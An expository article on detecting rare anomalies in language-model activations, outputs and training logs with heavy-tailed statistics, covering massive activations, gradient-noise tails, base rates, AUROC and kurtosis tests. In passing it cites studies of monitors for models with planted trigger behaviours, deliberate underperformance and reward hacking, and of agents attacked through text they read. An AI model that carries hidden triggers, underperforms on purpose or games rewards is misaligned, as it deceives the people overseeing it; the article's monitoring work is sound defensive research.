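# Detecting rare, bursty anomalies in neural network activations, outputs and training logs with heavy-tailed statistics

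## What is watched, what counts as an anomaly, and how detectors are judged

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics that looks for observations unlike the rest. It has long been used in fraud detection, network security and industrial maintenance. Neural networks are a newer and more difficult subject for it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on examples, and every stage produces numbers that nobody designed and few people can interpret. These numbers may contain traces of a hardware fault, a planted behaviour or a training run about to fail. Such events are rare and often arrive in clusters, and the ordinary numbers around them are so uneven that an extreme value alone is weak evidence of an anomaly.

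### Three streams of numbers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer takes in a list of numbers for the token and outputs another list. An activation is a number that a unit inside the network outputs for a given input and position. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tests a monitor on models including Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers that each output 4,096 numbers per token. That is 131,072 activations for one token and 131 million for a text of a thousand tokens. The monitor uses only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to answer, so it needs very little compute but cannot detect anything that first goes wrong in the middle of an answer.

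A second stream is the text the model writes. The usual score is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) uses the mean surprisal of a text as its anomaly score, and warns that a high value means the text was poorly predicted, not that it is malicious. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an example of anomalous output. From 25 August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of the company's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. Engineers rolled the change back on 2 September.

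Suppose a stray token of this sort has a true probability of one in a million. Its surprisal is then 13.8 (in natural logarithms), against perhaps 1 for an ordinary token, so it stands out on its own. But it raises the mean over a thousand-token answer only from 1 to 1.013. The probabilities also have to come from a healthy copy of the model, because the faulty servers gave the stray tokens high probabilities.

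Training logs are the third stream. At each training step, the model predicts a batch of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicted (for a language model, this is again mean surprisal). The training program then computes the gradient, a vector with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which the loss would change with that weight. The gradient norm is the length of this vector, a single number per step. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) published such a log for a model with 1.6 billion weights. The log covers 80,957 steps and has a median gradient norm of 0.129. The alarm rule was to skip five steps whenever the norm exceeded 5, and two batches in the entire run triggered it, with norms of 5.78 and 6.88.

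### Four kinds of anomaly

Those two batches are examples of the simplest kind of anomaly, a single extreme value. Donaghy and colleagues found that large norms outside the warm-up phase occurred at isolated steps, with immediate recovery. They suspect unusual batches, such as very repetitive text, more than training instability.

A burst is a run of extremes close together in time. Bhatia (2022), in *Streaming Anomaly Detection*, calls the equivalent in network traffic a microcluster, a sudden group of suspiciously similar connections such as a denial-of-service attack produces. Connections that would be unremarkable alone become anomalous when thousands arrive within a minute. Loss spikes in training logs, which are sudden jumps in loss above its recent level, often come in bursts too, so *K2-Horizon* (2026) counts them in episodes, most of which are brief. How visible a burst is also depends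 on which data one examines. Another of Anthropic's three faults sent requests to the wrong servers, and because the routing was "sticky", a user with one misdirected request was likely to have several in a row. The fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour, and less than 0.0004% of requests on one partner's cloud platform.

Some anomalies contain no extreme value. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. No single use was alarming, but the rate had shifted lastingly. The shift was found because a safety researcher who had run into the word a few times asked for it to be added to a list of verbal tics to check. An earlier OPEN-1B run also had a gradual shift, when a fault in the low-precision attention code made the gradient norm rise slowly from about step 25,000.

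The last kind is a faint change spread over many units. Suppose that 400 units each move by a quarter of a standard deviation in the same direction. No single unit looks unusual, but if the units vary independently, their average moves by five of its own standard deviations. Min and colleagues designed their score to detect such changes. It combines deviations across all layers and can be high even when no single layer is far from normal.

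An anomaly signature is the pattern an anomaly would produce in the data, including which units it affects, how strongly and for how long. A statistic suited to one signature can be nearly useless for another. Among 400 independent Gaussian units, the largest value is usually about 3 standard deviations above the mean even without an anomaly, so monitoring the maximum would miss a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in every unit. If instead one unit jumps to 8 standard deviations while the rest stay unchanged, the maximum reveals it at once, but the average moves by only 0.4 of its own standard deviations.

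### Detection as a test against reference data

The detectors all work in roughly the same way. Someone collects reference data from normal operation and chooses an anomaly score, a number that grows as the data look less like the reference. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm on normal data, and power is the probability of an alarm when the anomaly is present. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power.

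A false-alarm rate can be interpreted only if its unit is given, such as per token or per answer. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that if a normal case offers n independent chances for an alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten chances at 5% each, that is 40%. By the same formula, a detector that fires wrongly on one token in 10,000 will interrupt nearly one in ten normal answers of a thousand tokens. If the alarms depend on one another, the chance of at least one lies between p and the smaller of np and 1. For a continuously monitored stream, engineers often prefer the average run length, which is the mean number of normal observations between false alarms.

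Any such false-alarm rate holds only if the reference data resemble the normal operation that the detector will meet. Min and colleagues set their threshold for 10% false alarms on 200 clean examples. On new clean inputs to models with planted behaviours, the average rate was between 12% and 16%, depending on the model. Gao tested monitors on software agents under attack through the text they read, with thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms. The rate was 18.7% for a monitor that used activations and 20% for one that combined activations with visible text. Gao puts the probability of an excess as large as the activation monitor's at under 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so the two sets probably differed.

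In training logs, what counts as normal changes over time, since the loss falls as the model learns. *K2-V2* (2025) therefore compares each loss with the median of a trailing window, about 1% of the run. It divides the difference by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median. For Gaussian data that product equals the standard deviation, but a few extreme values barely affect it. A result above 5 counts as a spike. Because the reference moves with the data, it absorbs any drift that is slow enough, so this method could miss a gradient creep like OPEN-1B's.

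Strict thresholds also need a lot of reference data. Gao shows that certifying a false-alarm rate a with 95% confidence from observed scores alone requires at least log(0.05) / log(1 − a) independent normal cases. That is 59 cases for a rate of 5% and about 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. With fewer cases, one must assume something about the shape of the tail beyond the data.

### Heavy tails

Intuition based on the Gaussian bell curve is misleading for heavy tails, in which extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. The standard example is a power law, where the probability that X exceeds a large value x is proportional to x to the power −α. The exponent α is called the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 3, doubling the threshold makes an exceedance only eight times rarer, however high the threshold already is. Extreme value theory, the branch of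 statistics that studies maxima and threshold exceedances, instead uses a shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/α for a power law. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means a light tail, and a negative ξ means the distribution has a finite upper limit (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*).

A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom looks much like a Gaussian in the middle but has a tail index of 3. Measured in its own standard deviations, it compares with the Gaussian as follows.

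| Distance from the mean, either side | Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| beyond 3 standard deviations | 1 in 370 | 1 in 72 |
| beyond 5 standard deviations | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 309 |
| beyond 10 standard deviations | 1 in 7 × 10^22 | 1 in 2,400 |

The middle row can be applied to the 131,072 activations that one token produces in Llama-3-8B. If they were Gaussian, a value beyond five standard deviations would appear about once in 13 tokens. If they followed the t distribution, about 420 such values would appear at every token, none of them anomalous. Real activations can be more irregular than either distribution, partly because many models have massive activations, which are very large values that appear at a few fixed units during normal operation. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and counting in standard deviations is meaningless. Kurtosis,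 a popular measure of how far a few values dominate, has the same problem when α is 4 or less.

### Rare anomalies and the base rate

Suppose that one output in a million is anomalous, and that a detector has 90% power at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 outputs. In a million outputs, the detector raises on average 0.9 true alarms and 100 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. Raising the power to 100% would only increase the true alarms from 0.9 to 1. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% power, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1.1 million.

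Computer security researchers faced this problem long ago. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation with 100,000 loggable events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. At one false alarm per thousand events, only about 2% are correct. An automatic second check may well be able to handle the resulting hundred false alarms a day, but Axelsson was concerned with human operators. Studies of plant operators led Axelsson to think that most would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

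Published evaluations commonly summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one, with ties counted as half. A detector that performs at chance has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how rare the anomaly is, but the share of flags that are correct does. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violence, illustrates this for an AUROC of 0.70. About 70% of "high-risk" flags are correct when half of the people are true cases, but only about 10% are correct when 3% of the people are true cases.

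AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, and nearly all of them are far too lax to use. A detector that catches nothing at false-alarm rates below 1 in 10,000 and everything above that has an AUROC of 0.9999, but it is worthless for the one-in-a-million problem. Another detector might score half of the anomalies above every normal case and rank the other half at random. It would find half of the anomalies with no false alarms, yet its AUROC would be only 0.75.

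Milder versions of this reversal occur in practice. *SPARC* (2026) compared two language models on an authorship-recognition test for speech and found AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.789. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one accepted 12.1% of the true matches and the other 1.1%, though coarse, rounded scores may account for part of the gap. In a starker example from Gao, an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. These two results are not strictly comparable, because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts and the detections over cases of up to ten, and 38 cases is a small sample. But an operator would have had to work with the cases. AUROC is a poor guide for rare anomalies, and power at a stated, very low false-alarm rate is a better measure.

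### When the signature is unknown

Detection is easier when one knows what to look for, and most existing detectors of hidden behaviour in language models assume this knowledge. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) reviewed methods for detecting planted triggers, deliberate underperformance, reward hacking and censorship. They found that most of these methods assume a form of trigger or a suspect topic, or rely on labelled examples.

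Detectors have to make some assumption about the data. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when normal and anomalous data never overlap, because any finite sample of normal data is consistent with infinitely many boundaries for the normal region. Detection becomes learnable if there is a minimum gap between the two, but the amount of data needed has no fixed bound unless the normal region is limited in size.

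*No Free Lunch* (2023) argues that each additional attribute a detector watches weakens detection in all the others, so no detector can work for every type of anomaly. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that, in a simplified Gaussian setting, the gap between power and false-alarm rate shrinks as one over the square root of the number of attributes. If this scaling held, watching 4,096 units instead of the one that matters would make the gap 64 times smaller.

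These results concern worst cases and simple models, and they leave open many cases where the anomaly is only partly described. For example, one might assume that it is large, brief, or confined to a few units, without knowing which units or when. When the anomaly's signature is unknown, detection depends on which of these weak assumptions are enough and how much power remains at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

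## How heavy-tailed ordinary activations and gradients already are

In a healthy language model, a few activations are more than a thousand times larger than the typical one on every input, and gradients are also very uneven in size. A detector built on the simplest assumption about an unknown anomaly, that it is large, therefore has to distinguish anomalies from large values that are normal.

### Massive activations

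Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the list of numbers it received, through a residual connection, so a number written in an early layer stays until a later layer cancels it.

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations through five models. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. Massive activations first appeared inside the feed-forward blocks of the earliest layers. In LLaMA and Qwen models, these blocks multiply two intermediate lists of numbers together, and the massive activations emerged in the product. GPT-2 also has massive activations but does not use this multiplication,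 so it cannot be the only cause.

Residual connections then carry the values through the middle layers. When Raman and colleagues removed them from LLaMA-13B, massive activations disappeared from the middle layers and remained only near the beginning and the end. The last layers add values of the opposite sign at the same units. The table gives the largest example in each of four models, all on the first token.

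| Model | Unit | Early layers | Last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 788 | −300.5 | +299.75 (last layer only) |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4743 | −1,211 | +415 and +824 |
| GPT-2 | 1591 | −450 | +170 and +277 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 458 | −9,057 | +9,178 and +2,688 |

In the first three models, the late values cancel the early one to within 3%.

The preference for the first token is related to attention. At each token, an attention head's weights over the tokens it can read must add up to 1. When there is nothing useful to copy, the weight still has to go somewhere, and it often goes to the first token, which every later token can read. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In these models the first token can read only itself, so its activations do not depend on the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same start marker, the first token's activations are identical for every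 input, apart from rounding.

### Whether models need them

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) describes two views of massive activations. Some researchers consider them a by-product of the architecture, because several changes to the attention mechanism shrink them with little or no harm to the model's predictions. Others think they are useful, because attention sinks stop the representations of different tokens from blending together in deep networks, and some computations that respond to a trigger provably need a sink.

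Experiments that remove massive activations have had mixed results. Raman and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean surprisal, on Wikipedia text. Setting the massive values to zero at the output of the feed-forward block raised LLaMA3.1-8B's perplexity from 6.9 to about 21,600, effectively destroying the model. Setting them to zero one step earlier, before the block's final matrix, raised it only to 7.1. GPT-2's perplexity barely changed in either case. The two LLaMA results are hard to reconcile, because they also report that the earlier intervention stops massive activations from appearing anywhere downstream.

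Vemula tested the by-product view by changing the architecture. An ordinary model uses one list of numbers as both its working memory and its final answer, and massive activations might be a makeshift way of keeping something in that list stable. Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with two lists. Layers could overwrite the first but only add to the second, which the model used to produce its answer. An outlier still appeared in the second list, mainly on the first token and at the same unit as in the first list.

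This is some evidence that the outliers have a function. But Vemula also trained an ordinary model with query-key normalisation, which rescales the numbers that determine attention weights. That model had much smaller outliers and about the same perplexity, which fits the by-product view just as well. For a detector, the cause matters less than the fact that healthy models have outliers whose size depends on the architecture. A baseline from one model is therefore of little use for another.

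### Kurtosis by depth and during training

Kurtosis roughly measures how uneven activations are across a whole layer. In *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, Kaliaperumal (2026) measured it in BERT-base, an older language model with 110 million parameters, after training it to judge whether a sentence answers a question. He used only 64 inputs and one training run, and reported plain kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian.

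| Where in the model | Kurtosis | Share of squared magnitude in the top 1% of units |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (input) | 9 | 15% |
| Layer 1 | 14 | 21% |
| Layer 2 | 41 | 29% |
| Layer 4 | 73 | 37% |
| Layer 10 | 135 | 49% |
| Layer 11 | 271 | 55% |
| Pooler (final summary) | 73 | 53% |

BERT-base has 768 units per layer, so at layer 11 about eight of them account for 55% of the squared magnitude. Differences in scale between units can produce a kurtosis of 271 even if no single unit has heavy tails. Suppose every unit were Gaussian with mean zero. The kurtosis of the pooled layer would be about 88 if eight units shared the 55% equally, and about 700 if one unit held all of it. The measured value lies between the two. If Kaliaperumal pooled the units of each layer, as the discussion of dominant channels suggests, the measured kurtosis is weak evidence of how often any one unit departs from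 its own normal range.

Kurtosis also changes as a model trains. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, tracked it while designing models that can train in 8-bit arithmetic, where very large values overflow. They computed it across the units of each token without subtracting the mean, so their values are not directly comparable with Kaliaperumal's. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, one Llama-style and one designed to suppress outliers. The losses were similar, but some activations in the Llama-style model reached a kurtosis orders of magnitude higher than in the other model. In the model designed to suppress outliers, the kurtosis of the attention queries, keys and values kept rising, but at a slowing rate.

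The loss in one of their 8-bit runs diverged at around 15 billion tokens. Kurtosis had left its usual slow-growth curve after about 3 billion tokens, while the gradient norm did not spike consistently until 12 billion. A false-alarm rate can't be estimated from a single run examined in hindsight. Still, the early sign was a departure from the expected curve, whereas a fixed limit on kurtosis would have to allow for healthy growth and for differences between architectures.

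### Size and persistence

A high kurtosis does not show whether the same unit is responsible every time, so Vemula measured size and persistence separately. For size, Vemula averaged each unit's magnitude over all tokens and divided the largest average by the median average. Persistence was the fraction of layers in which the same unit was the largest outlier. A third measure, start-token concentration, was the largest outlier's magnitude on the first token divided by its average over all tokens. The results for the 290-million-parameter models were as follows.

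| Model | Size ratio | Persistence | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Query-key normalisation | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Protected list | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Protected list, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |

The last model's outlier was both the smallest and the most persistent. The table also weakens Vemula's conclusion that the protected list recreated the familiar pattern, because the ordinary model's outlier was no larger on the first token than elsewhere.

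For anomaly detection, an outlier's persistence across inputs matters most. An outlier that does not depend on the input is normal, however large it is. For example, a unit that outputs −300 at the start of every text carries no information about the current text, but a unit that normally stays between −1 and 1 and suddenly outputs 10 may well carry some.

### The dispute over gradient noise

Training estimates the gradient from one batch of examples at a time. Gradient noise is the difference between this estimate and the gradient over the whole dataset, and its tail affects how often a healthy run produces an alarmingly large gradient norm.

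Theorists long assumed that gradient noise was Gaussian, because a batch gradient averages many examples and the central limit theorem makes such averages Gaussian. But the theorem requires a finite variance. If the gradients of single examples have a power-law tail with α below 2, their sums converge instead to an α-stable distribution, which has the same tail index and an infinite variance. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argued that this happens in practice. They found that the noise was far from Gaussian in image classifiers of many sizes, and that larger batches hardly changed the tail index. They assumed that every coordinate of the gradient (one per weight) has the same α and scale.

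Their method of estimation is still in use. The sum of n independent α-stable variables is distributed like a single one multiplied by n^(1/α). One can therefore divide the data into blocks of n numbers, add up each block, and compare the sums with the single values:

α estimate = log n / (mean log |block sum| − mean log |single value|)

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, applied this formula to a language model with 287 million parameters. At each of eight checkpoints, they computed gradients for 32 batches of 256 texts, subtracted the average gradient, and put the results for each weight matrix into one list. The estimates of α were near 2, the Gaussian value, for the attention matrices, slightly lower for the first matrix of the feed-forward block (MLP-up), and between about 1.18 and 1.27 for the second (MLP-down). The blocks for an MLP-down matrix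 work out to 8,192 numbers each. Sums of that many Gaussian values would be about 90 times as large as single values, compared with about 1,800 times for α = 1.2.

Zhang and Lin call these figures descriptive estimates for pooled coordinates, and the caution is justified. If the coordinates are independent Gaussians with different standard deviations σ, and each block contains a representative mixture, the formula gives

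1/α estimate ≈ 1/2 + (½ log mean(σ²) − mean(log σ)) / log n

The term in brackets is zero only if all the scales are equal. Otherwise it is positive and pushes the estimate below 2. For example, if 1% of the coordinates have a standard deviation 100 times that of the rest, blocks of 8,192 give an estimate of about 1.33, even though nothing in the data has a heavy tail. Correlation between coordinates can also lower the estimate. In the extreme case where all n numbers in a block are identical, their sum is n times as large as one of them, and the estimate is 1.

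The MLP-down matrix is a likely place for this. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, and these activations include the ones in which Raman and colleagues saw massive values first appear. The matrix's low estimates may therefore partly reflect unequal activations.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested the pooling objection in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*. They froze a small image network with 62,006 parameters and computed its gradient for thousands of batches. They tested the distribution across parameters within each batch, and a power law passed for 81.8% of batches and a Gaussian for 0.3%. They also tested the distribution across batches for each parameter, which isolates the noise in that parameter, and a Gaussian passed for 66.8% of parameters and a power law for none. About 95% of parameters should have passed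 the Gaussian test if the noise in all of them were Gaussian, so a sizeable minority had some other distribution.

Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, responded by fitting the gradient noise of individual parameters, 150 in each of three larger image networks. An α-stable distribution with a separate α for each parameter had a smaller error than a Gaussian in all three networks (0.65 against 1.39 in one). The stable family has an advantage in this comparison because it includes the Gaussian (α = 2) and has an extra parameter to adjust. A stable distribution with one α for the whole network fitted worse than the Gaussian in all three, which is evidence against the original assumption of a common tail index.

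Studies also disagree about the effect of batch size. Panigrahi (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, found the noise best described as Gaussian for batches of 256 and above, at least early in training, and *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) attributes the apparent heavy tails to batches that are too small. Pooling the coordinates could explain why Şimşekli and colleagues saw so little effect from batch size. A larger batch makes the noise in each coordinate more nearly Gaussian, but it shrinks the noise in all of them by about the same factor, so the differences in scale remain. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) used four diagnostics and placed the tail between that of a Gaussian and that of a lognormal, the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is Gaussian.

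Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports results consistent with a tail index of about 1.5 when training a 70-million-parameter language model. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also finds heavy tails in language models, and notes that noise is typically more concentrated in image tasks. Zhang and Lin's image network is an exception, with estimated tail indices between 1.12 and 1.25. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the length of the whole error vector, one number per batch, instead of pooling coordinates. When the model Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned, histograms of these lengths closely resembled samples from a fitted heavy-tailed model. However, histograms mostly show how well the middles of two distributions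 match, and the rarest values matter more for detecting anomalies.

Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, take a middle position, in which the noise can have tails as heavy as a lognormal's but has finite moments of every order. They also note that the noise is bounded when the dataset is finite and the weights are fixed, so a power law can hold only over a limited range.

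The choice between a lognormal and a power law may make little difference within the range of the data, but it makes a large one beyond it. For example, a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 and a power law with α = 1.5 can both give a probability of 1 in 730 of exceeding 20 times the lognormal's median. At 400 times that median, the probability is 1 in 65,000 under the power law and about 1 in a billion under the lognormal.

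### A baseline for each unit and position

Suppose a detector pools the 4,096 activations of one token in an early layer of LLaMA3.1-8B and raises an alarm at five standard deviations. On the first token, unit 788 outputs about −300 and unit 1384 about −275. If the other units had a standard deviation of 0.3, these two would raise the pooled standard deviation to 6.4 and the threshold to 32. The detector would raise an alarm on every text because of these two units, yet miss an anomaly in another unit that was 100 times the ordinary spread. Using the MAD instead would lower the threshold to about 1.5, so the detector would catch that anomaly, but the same two units would still cause false alarms.

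A separate baseline for each unit is not enough if it pools all positions. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the single value of −300 gives unit 788 a standard deviation of at least 9.5, so a value of 40 in the middle of the text would go unnoticed. The first token needs its own baseline, and so do delimiters such as full stops, where Vemula notes that massive activations can also occur. The remaining positions can probably share one. With these baselines, a detector can also flag a value of −300 in the wrong place, or its absence from the first token, which no search for large values would find.

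Storing a median and a MAD for each of the model's 131,072 layer outputs takes about 262,000 numbers per type of position, which is negligible compared with eight billion weights. A fixed start marker makes the MAD on the first token almost zero, so the detector needs a minimum spread to avoid treating rounding errors as anomalies.

Each weight matrix needs its own gradient baseline, updated during training. Zhang and Lin found that the noise generally grew with the gradient, and in the Qwen3-4B experiments it was larger when the weights were further from their final values.

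Giving each unit its own baseline removes differences in scale between units, but not any heavy tail within a unit. Xie and colleagues tested parameters individually, and about a third still failed the Gaussian test. The false-alarm rate of a five-standard-deviation threshold is therefore unknown until someone measures how often a unit exceeds it in normal operation.

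## Kurtosis as an anomaly detector

Kurtosis summarizes a set of numbers as a single value, which grows when a few of them lie far from the rest. It doesn't depend on which ones they are, so it is a natural first choice when nobody knows what an anomaly looks like. It also takes very little computation, but heavy-tailed data can produce high values without any anomaly.

### What kurtosis measures

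For numbers with mean m and standard deviation s, kurtosis is the average of ((x − m)/s)^4. Excess kurtosis is that average minus 3, the Gaussian value. The fourth power gives distant values much more weight. A number one standard deviation from the mean adds 1 to the sum, and a number ten standard deviations away adds 10,000. In a Gaussian, the 68% of values within one standard deviation of the mean supply less than 4% of the kurtosis, while the 5% beyond two standard deviations supply 55%. In any distribution, the values within one standard deviation can add at most 1 to the average, so Kaliaperumal's figure of 271 for a late layer of BERT-base comes almost entirely from values more than one standard deviation from the mean.

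Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that kurtosis provides almost no information about the sharpness of a distribution's central peak and that only the tails give it a clear meaning, though many people still read it as "peakedness". For example, if a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is squared and given a random sign, the density of the result is infinitely high at zero, yet its kurtosis is 2.78, below the Gaussian value of 3. A variable spread evenly between −1 and 1, except that one value in a thousand is +20 or −20, has a flat top and a kurtosis of about 298. MathWorld notes that a flat-topped distribution can have infinite kurtosis.

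### Sampling error and a worked example

The kurtosis of a Gaussian sample is rarely exactly 3. For n independent values its standard error is about √(24/n), or 0.077 for 4,096 units and 0.049 for 10,000 values. Shim (2025), in *When Normality Tests Detect Equilibrium Distributions of Finite N-Body Systems*, uses this to estimate how many values are needed to detect an excess kurtosis of k:

n ≈ 24 (z₁ + z₂)² / k²

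Here z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate and z₂ on the power. For a two-sided test with 5% false alarms and 90% power, they are 1.96 and 1.28. Detecting an excess kurtosis of 0.5 then requires about 1,000 values, and detecting 0.1 requires about 25,000. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 raises the number needed to detect 0.5 to about 2,570.

Shim compared the rule with simulations, using 100 samples per setting. For an excess of −0.27, the rule predicts 50% power at about 1,240 values, but the Jarque–Bera test, which combines kurtosis with skewness (a measure of asymmetry), needed about 2,000. Most of the gap comes from that test's stricter threshold, which is equivalent to 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.96 when the skewness is zero. With this threshold, the rule predicts 1,930. The rule is less accurate for small samples. At an excess of −0.86 and 100 values, the adjusted rule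 predicts 24% power, but the test's simulated power was 2%. The simulations are only a partial check because Shim's distributions have lighter tails than a Gaussian, whereas most anomalies would make the tails heavier.

A single outlier's effect can be calculated directly. In a large Gaussian sample with standard deviation 1, replacing one typical value with x changes the kurtosis by approximately

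(x⁴ − 6x² + 3) / n

The negative term arises because the outlier also inflates the standard deviation used to measure it. Suppose a sample has 10,000 values and a kurtosis of 3. Replacing one value with 10 raises the kurtosis to 3.92, an increase of about 19 standard errors. Replacing one with 6 raises it only to 3.11, about 2 standard errors, although a value that large would occur in only one Gaussian sample in 50,000. The maximum is therefore better for detecting a single value of this size. But ten values of 6 raise the kurtosis by about 20 standard errors, so a burst of moderate outliers can trigger an alarm even when a single one would not.

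### Units, tokens and directions

Activations form a table with one row per token and one column per unit, and the user has to choose which entries to compute kurtosis over. Kurtosis across the units of one token identifies an unusual token. Each unit has to be standardised against its own baseline first, or massive activations will dominate. Even then, kurtosis does not change when all the values shift or stretch together, so it would miss a fault that doubled every standardised activation or shifted every unit by a quarter of a standard deviation.

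A unit that is usually quiet and occasionally very active has high kurtosis across tokens, but healthy units can behave this way too. For example, a unit that responds to a rare word might output 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, which gives a kurtosis of about 998. Neighbouring tokens tend to have related activations, so the true standard error of the kurtosis is larger than √(24/n).

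The third option is to combine units by taking a weighted sum of their activations on each token, then computing the kurtosis of these sums across tokens. The weights define a direction in activation space. Suppose the faint shift from the earlier example, a quarter of a standard deviation in each of 400 independent Gaussian units, occurs on one token in a thousand. The excess kurtosis of any single unit is then about 0.000004, which would take 17 trillion tokens to detect by Shim's rule. The average of the 400 units has an excess kurtosis of 0.59, which is 12 standard errors above zero with 10,000 tokens.

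This works only if the direction is known. Otherwise one can search for the direction with the most extreme kurtosis, and "extreme" has to include unusually low values. To see why, suppose that the tokens form two Gaussian groups with the same spread, whose means are d standard deviations apart. If the groups make up fractions p and q of the data, the excess kurtosis is

pq(1 − 6pq)d⁴ / (1 + pq d²)²

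For groups four standard deviations apart, it changes with the size of the smaller group as follows.

| Share of tokens in the smaller group | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.25 |
| 1% | +1.78 |
| 5% | +2.81 |
| 10% | +1.78 |
| 21.1% | 0 |
| 50% | −1.28 |

A rare group forms a tail and raises the kurtosis, while two equal groups leave the middle of the distribution empty and lower it. A test for high kurtosis alone would therefore miss a behaviour that affects half of the tokens. When the smaller group makes up 21.1% of the tokens, the two effects cancel for any separation d between the groups, so even a two-sided test fails.

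Verzelen and Arias-Castro (2014), in *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models*, studied how well such searches can work when the two groups differ in only a few coordinates and the covariance is unknown. They adapted Malkovich and Afifi's 1973 projection test, which looks for the direction of extreme kurtosis. They found that even for the best possible test, halving the smallest detectable separation takes 256 times as much data when the groups are equal in size, and 64 times as much when they are not. They could prove only slower rates for the kurtosis search, because fourth powers are hard to control, so they proposed tests that replace the fourth power with lower ones and do reach the optimal rate. All of these tests are very hard to compute even for a moderate number of units, and they conjecture that no fast algorithm can match them. They also assume that neither group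 is vanishingly rare, so the theory does not cover the one-in-a-million case.

Searching for directions with high kurtosis also creates false positives. If there are fewer tokens than units, some direction will almost always place one token at 1 and all the others at 0. With 1,000 tokens and 4,096 units, the search can find a kurtosis of about 998 in pure Gaussian noise. A user needs many more tokens than units, or a small set of directions fixed in advance. The reference data must also go through the same search, since the threshold has to allow for the number of directions tried.

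### When kurtosis is the best test

Under some conditions, no comparable test detects outliers better than one based on kurtosis. In 1961, Thomas Ferguson studied outliers in normally distributed samples, including outliers drawn from a normal distribution with a larger variance. *Detection of Multivariate Outliers with Dispersion Slippage in Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Das and Sinha, 1986) extended his results for the larger-variance outliers to several variables and found that the locally optimal test uses Mardia's multivariate kurtosis. This statistic is the average fourth power of the observations' distances from the mean, where each distance is adjusted for the variances and correlations of the variables. With one variable, it is ordinary kurtosis.

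Outliers may instead have the usual variance but a shifted mean. Schwager and Margolin (1982), in *Detection of Multivariate Normal Outliers*, proved that, under very general conditions, the locally best invariant test for such outliers reports them when Mardia's kurtosis is large enough. An invariant test gives the same result when the origin or units of measurement change, and the locally best one has the highest power against outliers that barely differ from the other data.

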